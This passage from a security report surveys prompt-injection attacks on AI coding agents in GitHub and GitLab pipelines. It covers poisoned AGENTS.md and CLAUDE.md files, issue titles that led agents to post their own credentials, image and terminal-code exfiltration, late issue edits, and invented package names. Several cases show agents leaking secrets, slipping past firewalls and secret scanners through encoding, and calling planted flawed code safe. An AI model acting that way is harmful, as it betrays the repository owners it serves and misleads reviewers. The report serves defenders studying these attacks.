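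However, both stages worked in the same folder, and Codex loads the instruction file AGENTS.md from its working folder. Meged showed that an injected issue could get the first stage to write its own version of that file. The first stage could still return a correct classification, which the check between the stages would rightly accept. The second stage then loaded the stranger's instructions as if they were the owner's, and had the token to act on them.

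OpenAI had checked the answer that the first stage was supposed to produce but overlooked the files it could leave behind. The second stage assumed that anything in AGENTS.md came from the repository, which was true when the job began but might not have been by the time the second stage ran.

OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs, each with a fresh copy of the repository, so a file written in one no longer appears in the other. It also made the folder read-only for the agent and added AGENTS.md to the files the sandbox protects. Either of the last two changes would have blocked Meged's attack, but the split also covers other files that might influence the privileged stage and that nobody has thought to protect.

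Jobs in a workflow can share a build cache even when they use different folders, and the attack chain that Worty and Madder reported from the Codex issue labeller moved through that cache. A team that splits a workflow to isolate its jobs also has to check caches and stored build results, and decide what each job may accept from the one before. The safest thing to pass between jobs is a small value with a fixed form, such as an issue number or one label from a list.

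OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill warns that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. OpenAI's changes to its own workflow do not update copies that others maintain, and the new warning helps only those who go back and read the documentation.

### Checks that were never meant as boundaries

Anthropic at first did not treat the gap between its two lists of reading commands as a security flaw. According to Meged, the company replied that its threat model did not cover reading files outside the project and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to gain privileges or extract data. Its documentation for the action also warned that the filter for strangers' text could miss hidden instructions.

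There is a reasonable case for this position. On a developer's own machine, Claude works for someone who can already open those files, and the list of reading commands mainly saves that person from answering pointless questions. A vendor's promise that its text checks would stop a determined attacker would probably be false, and users might rely on it. The NCSC also assumes in its advice that such safeguards will sometimes fail.

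In a workflow, however, there was no developer to spare from permission prompts, and the same code's restriction on reading had to protect the runner's credentials from instructions in a stranger's issue. A maintainer who learns that a command is "read-only" may not realise that the vendor means only that it changes nothing. Meged advises users to find each such label, trace which later component relies on it, and "read the defaults, not the documentation". This is sound advice for a security team, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer who wants help labelling bug reports.

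Anthropic later acted more in line with Meged's view. After Meged showed that the files could contain secrets and that those secrets could be sent off the machine, the company closed the routes out, although at least one of those patches left reading unrestricted. A vendor that does not want to defend a check as a security boundary can still say so where people configure the action, and name the control to rely on instead.

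## Review comments and chat answers that leak data when posted or displayed

Stolen credentials are useless to an attacker while they stay on the runner, so it made sense for Anthropic to close the routes by which they could leave. But an agent that reviews code or answers issues has to publish what it writes, and nobody can close that route without making the agent useless. On a public repository, anyone can read a comment as soon as the agent posts it. Displaying an answer can also do harm, because a browser or terminal may act on parts of it instead of just showing them.

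### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack that made three coding agents publish their own credentials on GitHub. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, named it after the "command and control" servers that criminals usually use to direct malware. This attack needs no such server, because the attacker posts the instructions and collects the credentials on GitHub. Guan found the flaw in an Anthropic tool, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from two other companies.

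Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities and is separate from the Claude Code action, copied the pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt. It put no limits on Claude's tools, and Claude's process inherited all the job's environment variables. Instructions in a title led Claude to find the job's Anthropic key and repository token and report them as a security finding, which the review tool posted as a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, where fewer people would notice them.

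Opening a pull request can be enough to set off such an attack, as Guan writes, but only in some repositories. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* documentation recommends the `pull_request` trigger, which by default doesn't give secrets to jobs run on pull requests from forks. Guan acknowledges that some projects do give these jobs their secrets, for instance through `pull_request_target`.

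Google's Gemini CLI action ran on issues and put each issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. Injected text overrode Gemini's safety instructions, and Gemini posted its own API key as a public comment on the issue. Whether such an attack works depends on its wording. *GitInject* (2026) found that direct requests for a token in an issue failed against workflows built on Claude and Gemini.

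GitHub's Copilot agent starts when a user with write access assigns it an issue, and replies with a pull request. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, so the maintainer who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the service filters out hidden characters to reduce this risk. Guan's comment still reached the agent, so the filter may not have covered HTML comments at the time. Copilot then committed a file containing four encoded credentials to its pull request, where the attacker could download it.

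### Why blocking the network did not help

Three of GitHub's safeguards for the Copilot agent did not depend on the model's judgement. One removed credentials from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but, as with Gemini CLI, other processes on the machine still held them. Another scanned each change for secrets before the agent sent it to GitHub, but it recognised tokens by their usual format and so missed the encoded copies.

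The third defence was a firewall, which Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* presents as the mitigation for the agent's access to sensitive information. The firewall would have stopped an upload to the attacker's own server. It could not block GitHub, because the agent has to send its proposed code there, and a filter based on destination would let a stolen token through along with a bug fix. Blocking every site except GitHub would not have stopped Claude's or Gemini's comments either. In *GitLost*, Levi later used a public issue in the same way to extract data from an organisation's private repositories.

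The research paper *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, including Guan, 2026) therefore recommends restricting the outputs an outsider can see, such as comments and writes to connected services, as well as network access. This is easy for an agent that only chooses a label, but an agent that reviews code has to post free text.

### Small bounties and no advisories

All three companies confirmed the findings. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google paid $1,337, GitHub $500 and Anthropic $100. The amounts had little to do with severity, since Anthropic paid the least even though it had rated the flaw in its action critical, at 9.4 out of 10.

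None of the fixes Guan described in April removed the cause. Anthropic blocked one command Guan had used, but other commands could have the same effect. It also warned in its documentation that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It recommended a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve workflow runs for outside contributors. As at Cline, with that setting a maintainer would have seen the injected title before the agent ran. Google added warnings to Gemini's instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report because it could not reproduce the problem. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the case and called the exposure "a known consequence of the current runtime design", which it was looking for ways to restrict.

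Guan's main complaint was that none of the companies had published an advisory or obtained a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports Guan as saying that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw that has no CVE. In a comment piece that ThreatCluster reposted, The Register accused AI companies of dismissing flaws in their own products as "expected behavior".

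The companies did not answer Lyons's enquiries. Users needed a warning, even if there was good reason not to promise them a fix. The companies could argue that a CVE record normally names a fixed version, and that no version of these agents could be called safe from prompt injection. But Anthropic had changed its code, so anyone pinned to an older version was easier to attack than necessary. Google could issue an advisory for the same agent, as it showed nine days after Guan's post by publishing one on Gemini CLI's allowlist.

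### Vulnerable workflows and real attempts

Fendley and colleagues built a system that searches for workflows with this kind of weakness and tests attacks on private copies of them, using fake credentials. It examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and hijacked 4,174, mostly to steal credentials. The system could revise a failed attack and try again, so the count reflects what a persistent attacker could do. The researchers also allowed attacks that require an authorised user to start the agent after the attacker has planted the text, so a stranger acting alone might not be able to exploit every one of these workflows.

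Attempts on real projects appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own triage, review or pipeline agent. One, posted in Gemini CLI's repository in July 2026, tried to make the bot that looks for duplicate issues expose the repository token in encoded form. GitHub masks known secrets in workflow logs, but it would not have masked the encoded token.

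The true number of attacks is probably higher, because the search covered only HTML comments, and the injections Guan used against Claude and Gemini were in visible text. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack worked after the researchers stripped out HTML comments, but this encouraging result was almost inevitable because every attack in the collection was in an HTML comment. Stripping them is still an easy precaution that ensures the maintainer and the agent read the same text.

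### GitLab Duo's active HTML

In a chat window, the renderer is the program that acts on the model's output. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the site converts to HTML, the language of web pages. If the HTML includes an image, the browser requests it from the given address without waiting for a click. If that address points to an attacker's server and contains private data, the request sends the data to the attacker.

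Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (May 2025) describes how a stranger could use Duo, GitLab's Claude-based assistant, to steal other people's private code. Duo followed instructions hidden in descriptions, comments, commit messages and source files. It worked with the permissions of whoever was using it, so hidden text in a public project could direct it to that person's private projects. The victim only had to ask Duo an ordinary question about the public project.

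The leak was possible partly because the chat window rendered the answer line by line as the text arrived, before it could determine whether a line belonged to a code block that should only be displayed. HTML in the answer could therefore become active. GitLab passed the answer through DOMPurify, a widely used program that removes dangerous HTML, but by default DOMPurify keeps images, forms and links. That default is reasonable for a forum post by a stranger who does not know the reader's secrets, but Duo could read the victim's private code and put it into the HTML.

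Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab responded by preventing Duo from rendering images, forms and similar elements that point to domains outside gitlab.com. This stopped the demonstrated attack, but the protection fails if gitlab.com itself passes data to an outsider.

### CamoLeak and images from a trusted domain

GitHub had already made a similar fix. After a 2024 report that images in Copilot Chat could leak data from VS Code, it blocked images from untrusted domains, as Willison recounts in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. In June 2025, Legit Security found that the version of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website could leak data through a trusted domain.

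GitHub allowed browsers to load images only from its own domains. It served images hosted elsewhere through a relay called Camo, which fetches an image only if GitHub has signed the image's address. An injected instruction cannot make the model forge that signature. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* nevertheless showed that loading properly signed images could reveal private text to an outsider. The researcher extracted the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project.

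The attack started from a hidden comment in a pull request and could affect anyone who asked Copilot Chat about the request. It received a severity score of 9.6. By 14 August GitHub had switched off images in Copilot Chat, which is a more reliable fix than another rule about domains, and users lose little by it. The findings became public on 8 October. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, though Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations and no theft by an attacker.

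### Control codes in the terminal

Many coding agents display their answers in a terminal, which treats some character sequences, called control codes, as commands instead of printing them. These codes can, for example, change a colour or move the cursor. Attackers were abusing them long before language models existed. Mindgard's *AnsiEscaped*, which describes a security test, credits Leon Derczynski and the team behind the testing tool garak with identifying the risk that models might produce control codes.

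Rehberger, who later reported the Copilot settings flaw, described a small test program in *Terminal DiLLMa* (Embrace The Red, December 2024). The program sent a file or web page to a model for a summary and printed the reply unchanged to the terminal. Instructions in the page led the model to produce control codes that cleared the screen and changed its colours. Other codes hid text, wrote to the user's clipboard or created links containing data from the prompt. On Apple's terminal, one code could make the computer look up an internet address, which leaked information without a click.

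The danger depended heavily on the terminal. VS Code's terminal required confirmation before opening a link, and Apple's did not support clickable links. The experiments show that a tool that prints summaries but never runs commands can still let a stranger's text affect the user's machine. Rehberger used a purpose-built program, so it remains unclear from these experiments which commercial coding tools were vulnerable.

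### What output checks can and cannot catch

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning with forms that the renderer displays rather than interprets. If a site escapes the angle brackets around an HTML image tag, the reader sees the tag as text and the browser doesn't request the image. Rehberger's remedy for terminals likewise prints each control character as a visible symbol. Escaping has to suit the place of display, because HTML escaping leaves terminal codes intact and terminal escaping doesn't affect HTML. Escaping would not have helped in Comment and Control, where the stolen keys were ordinary letters and digits that GitHub displayed correctly.

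Full escaping also removes formatting that users want, so chat products usually allow some of it. They can remove remote images, which stops browsers from requesting them automatically. Links are harder to give up, but they need a click, so a product can show the full address and ask the user to confirm. However, few users would recognise their own data encoded at the end of a long address. An answer with no images or links can still mislead its reader. Legit Security also got Duo to recommend a malicious package and to describe a harmful merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) as safe.

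For terminals, Rehberger also suggests allowing only the control characters that a program needs. This filter does not stop harmful text made of ordinary characters, such as a command that the user copies and runs.

Secret scanning is the only one of these checks that looks for the stolen data itself. In June, GitHub extended it from Copilot's code to code that Claude and Codex write in a repository (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Scanners are good at catching a key that an agent includes by mistake, but the Copilot case showed how easily an attacker can disguise one. A harness could do better than a general scanner because it has access to the job's exact secrets and could search every comment for them and their common encodings before posting. Fendley and colleagues built a check like this to decide whether their attacks had succeeded, and it can have a model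 write a decoder for unusual encodings. As a defence, it would still miss any disguise that the decoder failed to undo.

Scanners of this kind don't recognise confidential material that isn't a credential. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports a leak that involved no attacker. Developers had asked agents to prove that user interface changes worked. The agents worked from the command line, where GitHub offers no way to attach an image to a pull request, so some published the screenshots in public repositories. The company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records and unreleased features.

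In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. A company that scanned only its own repositories would therefore have missed most of them, even with software that could read screenshots. Glow Labs recommends that security teams configure agents so that they cannot work unattended. A developer could then refuse when the agent proposed to create a public repository.

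## Proposed code and package names that carry the attack into a repository

A coding agent can also do harm with output that nobody runs straight away. It may propose a workflow, a documentation page or a new dependency (an outside package that the code needs). The harm comes when someone triggers the workflow, publishes the page or installs the package. The delay gives people and scanners a chance to catch the problem if they inspect the right thing in time.

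### A feature request that changed after approval

GitHub released its Copilot coding agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025. On 21 May, Khan, who later found the flaw in Cline's triage bot, reported that an outsider could use the agent to steal a repository's secrets. The attack, which Khan describes in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, began with an ordinary feature request.

A maintainer would read the request, find nothing wrong and assign it to Copilot, which read the issue a little later. Researchers who found the same flaw independently put the gap at about three seconds in Boost Security's *Split-Second Side Doors*. In that time the attacker could edit the issue to add instructions the maintainer had not approved. Once Copilot had read them, the attacker could restore the original text and delete the edit from the issue's history.

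Khan also hid instructions in parts of an issue that few people inspect, but considers this less serious than the late edit because a careful maintainer could have found them. The text added in the late edit did not exist when the maintainer looked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and Anthropic's action once had a similar one.

In Khan's test, Copilot added the requested file and also a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger. Because Copilot might write a dangerous workflow, GitHub required a person with write access to approve every workflow run that Copilot triggered, but not runs that other people triggered. Copilot pushes its work to a branch of the original repository, and at the time GitHub took the workflow file for this trigger from whichever branch a pull request targeted, as in the Nx attack. An outsider could therefore start the new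 workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch, even if nobody had merged or read Copilot's proposal. The workflow would run with access to the repository's secrets and a token with write access.

Within two days of the report, GitHub stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting such workflows. It closed the editing gap in July. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced a broader change, which took effect on 8 December 2025. GitHub now takes the workflow file for the `pull_request_target` trigger only from a repository's default branch, usually the main one. This protects every repository, including any that still has a flawed workflow on an old branch, as Nx did. Khan had also sent GitHub a second report, whose details remain private, and found that the flaw it described was still present on 2 December.

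Boost Security found the same kind of gap in automation that involved no language model. After a maintainer approved a stranger's pull request in a comment, a bot at NVIDIA copied it into the main repository for testing. An attacker could change the code between the approval and the copying. NVIDIA now requires the comment to name the exact commit (a saved version of the code), so the approval doesn't cover later changes. The Jupyter Notebook project already had a check for late changes, but it looked up the wrong value, found nothing, and skipped the comparison without reporting an error.

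### A harmful page proposed to a documentation project

In 2026, Microsoft reported an attempted attack in a fork of a major open-source documentation project, in the same article that describes a gap in the sandbox of Anthropic's action. The fork's workflow passed every new issue to an AI bot that could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Somebody opened an issue that looked like a request for a "diagnostic telemetry" feature but gave the bot a series of steps to follow. The bot found the page specified in the issue, added an image tag invisible to readers, and proposed the change.

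If someone had merged the change and published the page, the tag would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Session tokens keep people logged in to a site, so a thief may be able to use them to act as those people. Merging the change into the fork would not by itself have altered the original project's pages. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test payloads before either exploiting or disclosing them, so the attacker may have been a criminal or a researcher.

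Unlike the late edit in Khan's attack, the harmful text was there for a reviewer to find. The tag was visible in the changed source but not on the finished page. The attacker had no write access to the repository but did not need it, because the bot would prepare the change for anyone who opened an issue.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, but this bot may already have complied with it. The bot read strangers' text and could make changes, but none of the tools Microsoft lists gave it access to private data. The case supports Willison's objection that those two abilities can be dangerous even without such access. Limiting the bot to proposals helped, because somebody or something still had to merge them.

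### Package names that models invent

A model can also introduce a dangerous dependency even if no attacker has influenced anything it read. It can invent a plausible package name that an attacker has registered on a public registry. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

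In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available weights, had a rate of 4.8%. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in 2024, so the main change was that a leading open model had caught up.

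Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Giving the models retrieved package information cut the rate to 11.5%, still more than twice Churilov's highest figure.

All five models that Churilov tested produced the same 104 nonexistent package names. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of these names. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates and 127 shared names. Others still quote those figures, but the earlier method counted many correct Python imports as inventions because the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.

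Churilov tested models answering questions without a coding agent's tools. An agent that looks up a package before using it might make fewer of these mistakes, but one that runs the install command immediately might leave people no time to notice them.

#### How an accident differs from an injection

An attacker can exploit a package name that a model invents by predicting the name and waiting for the model to suggest it, without influencing the model. Training a model to resist injected instructions therefore does nothing to stop this attack, which involves no such instructions.

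An attacker can also make a model recommend a package of the attacker's choice. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious agent skills that do this, and distinguishes the attack from cases where a model invents a package name without being manipulated. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could also use invented names for injection, by registering a repository or skill name that agents tend to invent and filling it with instructions.

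Invented package names can spread through skills without any malice. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found that instructions in 237 GitHub repositories referred to an npm package, react-codeshift, that nobody had ever published. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a batch of 47 AI-written skills added to one repository in October 2025. A model had apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Most of the other repositories were direct copies of the first.

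Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and published a harmless placeholder. After the first day it got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. That is plausible, because unused packages normally get no downloads after the first day, but the downloads could also have come from people who copied the command.

### Whether attackers register invented names

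Most of the well-known cases are demonstrations rather than attacks. According to Aikido, a researcher named Lanyado registered a harmless package under an invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into one of its public repositories. The test showed that organisations would install such a package.

Churilov provides better evidence of what happens without a researcher's help. Of 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 appeared on the registries within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. This confirms that somebody registered an invented name with a malicious package, but not why they chose the name or whether anyone installed the package because a model had suggested it.

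The registrant may not have been a criminal either. OpenSourceMalware reports that bug bounty researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database from October 2024 to January 2025. It also cites an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of an attacker exploiting an invented name. As with Cline, the download figure doesn't measure the number of victims or show that a model sent anyone to the package.

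The models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before Churilov's tests. The registries had already removed those packages, so the suggestions were no longer dangerous in themselves, but models evidently keep recommending some names after registries remove the packages.

Churilov's list of shared names had also been public by mistake since 30 April. About 1% of the published names were registered in the following months, the same share as for the unpublished ones. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. It is some evidence that attackers were not rushing to use the list, though an attacker can produce a similar one by prompting the models.

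### Approval before workflows run

By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. When Copilot pushes a change, workflows don't run until a person with write access approves them. This lets a maintainer inspect the change before it runs where it could reach credentials, and GitHub advises paying particular attention to changes in workflow files. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn the requirement off (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Waiting for approval slows testing, but without it, code that nobody has read may gain write access or reach the repository's secrets.

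Khan expects developers to tire of approving these runs and automate the decision. If they do, the maintainer's reading of the original request becomes the last human check, and the late edit bypassed that check. GitHub has fixed that gap, but a maintainer can still overlook instructions in a long issue.

Boost Security suggests safeguards that do not depend on a single approval. A project can allow only administrators to change workflow files, and can make any job that needs valuable secrets wait for a separate reviewer. In Khan's attack, the first safeguard would have stopped Copilot from adding the workflow, and the second would have protected the secrets even after the workflow had started.

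Permission to run a workflow is also separate from permission to merge. According to Microsoft, the person who gives Copilot a task cannot approve the resulting pull request, so where a project requires approval, someone else has to give it. Since September 2026, that approval can come from another model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number. Administrators can limit the setting to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. Excluding workflow files seems wise, because a hostile change may mislead an AI reviewer too, a risk the GitInject experiments measured.

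### What reviewers and scanners catch

Maintainers seem somewhat warier of agents' changes than of people's. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that they merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 79.2% of people's in the same repositories. The gap was smaller for other pull requests (77.3% for agents and 83.5% for people). Agents' security changes tended to be large, which may partly explain their lower merge rate.

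The amount of human review varies by coding agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews for each Copilot pull request, while pull requests from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick reviews. The comparison is rough, because the study had review records for about half of Copilot's pull requests and only 5.4% of Codex's.

Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related submissions from agents and found that maintainers had merged many with weaknesses, including injection flaws. Rejections often had causes unrelated to security, such as inactivity or missing tests. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers sometimes merged code that had triggered new scanner warnings, with no visible security check or discussion,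 although most warnings concerned risky coding habits rather than severe flaws.

These studies mostly concern unintentional mistakes, so they cannot show how often reviewers would catch a planted change. A reviewer would probably notice an unrequested workflow in a small pull request, but could more easily miss a harmful line in a large pull request or an unfamiliar package that suits the task.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a model wrote a flaw. An AI tool's name on a merged change was poor evidence of this in the Nx case, and again in a repository belonging to the data company Snowflake. In June 2026 Wiz (2026) found a workflow there that had for five days let anyone run commands through an issue title. Wiz at first blamed a fix written by Copilot, but The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* reports that Copilot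 had changed a different file. Wiz now says it is unclear whether AI helped to write the change.

By default, GitHub runs CodeQL on code from Copilot, Claude and Codex. CodeQL is a static analyser, which means it looks for known patterns of error without running the code. GitHub also checks new dependencies against a database of known security problems. The agent then tries to fix any problems these checks find before it finishes the pull request. GitHub says that since October 2025 these checks and its secret scanner have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. Administrators can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026).

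CodeQL can also find unsafe workflows, and might well have flagged the one in Khan's test, which followed a familiar pattern. But a warning in the pull request would have come too late if the attacker had already started the workflow. The dependency check can miss a newly registered malicious package because the database may not include it yet.

### Checking packages before installation

Looking up each package name in the registry before installing it doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker has already registered the invented name. It catches only the harmless mistakes, where no package exists under that name. Spracklen and colleagues made this objection in 2024. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them, to eliminate invented ones. This check will also accept the attacker's package if its list of valid names comes straight from a public registry.

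Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry details. Half of the suspicious names in their tests already existed on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup would have passed them all. The classifier can only estimate which packages are suspicious, so it is better suited to flagging packages for human review than to deciding alone.

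A lockfile records the exact version of every package that a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents. An installer that follows it fetches the same files each time, which protects the project if an attacker later publishes a malicious version, as happened to Nx. It does not protect the project if the package was a bad choice to begin with. When an agent adds a package, it normally updates the lockfile too, so later installations repeat the mistake. A reviewer can at least see the new entry and question it.

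A dependency allowlist names the packages a project permits and blocks all others until somebody approves them. This is the strongest of these controls against invented names, because an attacker cannot add a package to the list by registering it. Approving a new package takes maintainers time, and they have to check who publishes it as well as whether it exists. The allowlist also has to apply on the machine where the agent works, since the agent may install a package and run its code before opening a pull request for a person to review.

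## GitInject: attacks and defences measured in live pipelines

Most evidence so far about coding agents in build pipelines comes from single incidents or from researchers showing that one attack works on one product. *GitInject* ran attacks on several vendors' agents under similar conditions and also measured how much useful work each defence prevented. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the London-based AI Sequrity Company, publicly released their test system, also called GitInject.

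### How the tests ran

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository on GitHub, adds the workflow under test and some source code, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the agent in a real job. When the job ends, GitInject checks GitHub for changes, such as a token in a comment, and deletes the repository. Because ordinary code reads the outcome from GitHub, injected text cannot influence the score.

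The researchers made one exception, for attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook something. Such an attack succeeds when the review leaves out a remark it should contain. Simple code cannot detect that, so a Gemini model judged the reviews and the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand.

GitInject assumes that the attacker is an outsider who can open issues and pull requests but cannot push to the main branch or read secrets, and that the job starts without anyone's approval. It tests eleven named attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Pairing each attack with the workflows it targeted gives 23 cases, of which 15 succeeded with at least one of the models tested. Each case ran five times per model, and the result for a given model was the same in all five runs.

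Most of the attacks tried to steal a credential or mislead a reviewer. One got Cline, running the small model GPT-4o-mini, to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. Another only ran up the owner's bill, using a pull request description of the maximum length. It worked against all four workflows, though it is more a nuisance than a takeover. One such pull request could make Claude do $1.11 worth of work, and even a refusal cost $0.32. The researchers multiplied these single-run costs to project a bill of $32 to $111 for a hundred such pull requests.

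### The same instruction in two places

The main finding is that a stranger can give an agent instructions by adding or changing CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md in a pull request. When a workflow reviews the request, a ready-made component called checkout usually copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, including the stranger's version of these files. The harness then loads them as the owner's guidance before the model has read any of the change it is supposed to review. AIShellJack had already shown how well poisoned rule files work in an editor when they are part of the project. In this attack the stranger only has to propose the file, and it can take effect before any maintainer has looked at it.

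To separate the effect of placement from that of wording, the researchers also put equivalent instructions in pull request descriptions and issues. Six of the nine models refused every attempt at theft or manipulation made this way, while seven complied when the instructions were in an instruction file. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) refused in the first case and complied in the second, so their response depended on where the instructions were. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused in both cases.

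The key for Google's models stays in the process that starts the agent's commands, where the agent can reach it. Two tests instructed the agent to recover this key. The attack failed in all 15 runs across three Gemini models when the instruction was in a pull request description, but succeeded every time when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

To check whether these uniform results depended on lucky phrasing, the researchers had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tried every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked from CLAUDE.md and failed from the pull request description. The check covers only one model and one workflow, with a single run per version, but it makes it unlikely that the results depended on the wording.

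*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a different setting. Coding agents were given identical malicious text in an ordinary debugging file, in a log, or in an error message from a program the agent had just run. The attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with the file and more than 90% of the time with the error message. A model's resistance to text from one source therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat the same text from another.

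*GitInject* also tests two attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The instruction-file attacks also worked on both. For one of the places where an attacker can put text, the outcome on Hugging Face differed from that on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers wrote both workflows themselves, using Claude Code, so the results do not show how GitLab's own assistant, Duo, would behave.

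### A reviewer that overlooked a planted flaw

In one attack, the pull request added a module meant to protect a web application against forged requests. It gives each visitor a secret token and checks that the token comes back with every form. The planted code compared the returned token with the original using an ordinary equality test, which stops at the first byte that differs, so someone who can measure response times precisely enough could work out the token one byte at a time. The agent ran no harmful command and revealed no secret during the attack.

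*GitInject* estimates that this takes about 8,192 requests (32 bytes with 256 possible values each), compared with as many as 2<sup>256</sup> for guessing the whole token at once. Over a real network, an attacker would need many more than 8,192 to average out random delays. It is still a well-known mistake that a security review ought to catch.

Claude caught the flaw in the token comparison when the pull request contained no instruction file. When the pull request also included a CLAUDE.md that put this kind of code outside the scope of the review, Claude reported only unrelated issues and said the token comparison was handled appropriately. The attack worked in every run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and similar files misled most of the OpenAI and Google models tested. A false notice in the pull request description was less effective. It misled GPT-4o-mini and two of Google's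 smaller Gemini models, but none of the Claude models.

This attack is hard to stop because a real project might well have such a rule. Large organisations assign security code to a separate team, and a reviewer that ignored the owner's division of work would be annoying to use. Nothing in the text shows that a stranger wrote it. Removing the agent's shell access does not help, because the attack doesn't need it. For projects that accept outside contributions, *GitInject* recommends that a person review whatever the agent approves, or that the agent's review count only as advice. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to merge the code, so the experiment did not measure how often a maintainer would find the flaw after reading a clean review.

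### Whose copy of the instruction file to load

The researchers expect this weakness to outlast the fixes for individual attacks. They argue that instruction files are useful because the agent obeys them, so removing that trust would remove the feature. This argument is only partly convincing, because a harness could load the file from the branch that the pull request would merge into. The agent would then still receive the owner's conventions without loading a stranger's changes to them.

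Anthropic took this approach for some configuration files after Tenable's report, but OSV's description of the fix does not mention CLAUDE.md, the file used in these experiments.

A maintainer can try to do the same in the workflow by deleting instruction files from a stranger's version before the agent starts. But the maintainer needs a complete list of the files the agent might load, and the vendor can extend that list with any release. During the study, the list grew from Markdown files to include custom commands in another format and custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test whether these newer file types could deliver an attack. The vendor knows which files its product loads, so it can exclude them much more easily than thousands of separate projects can.

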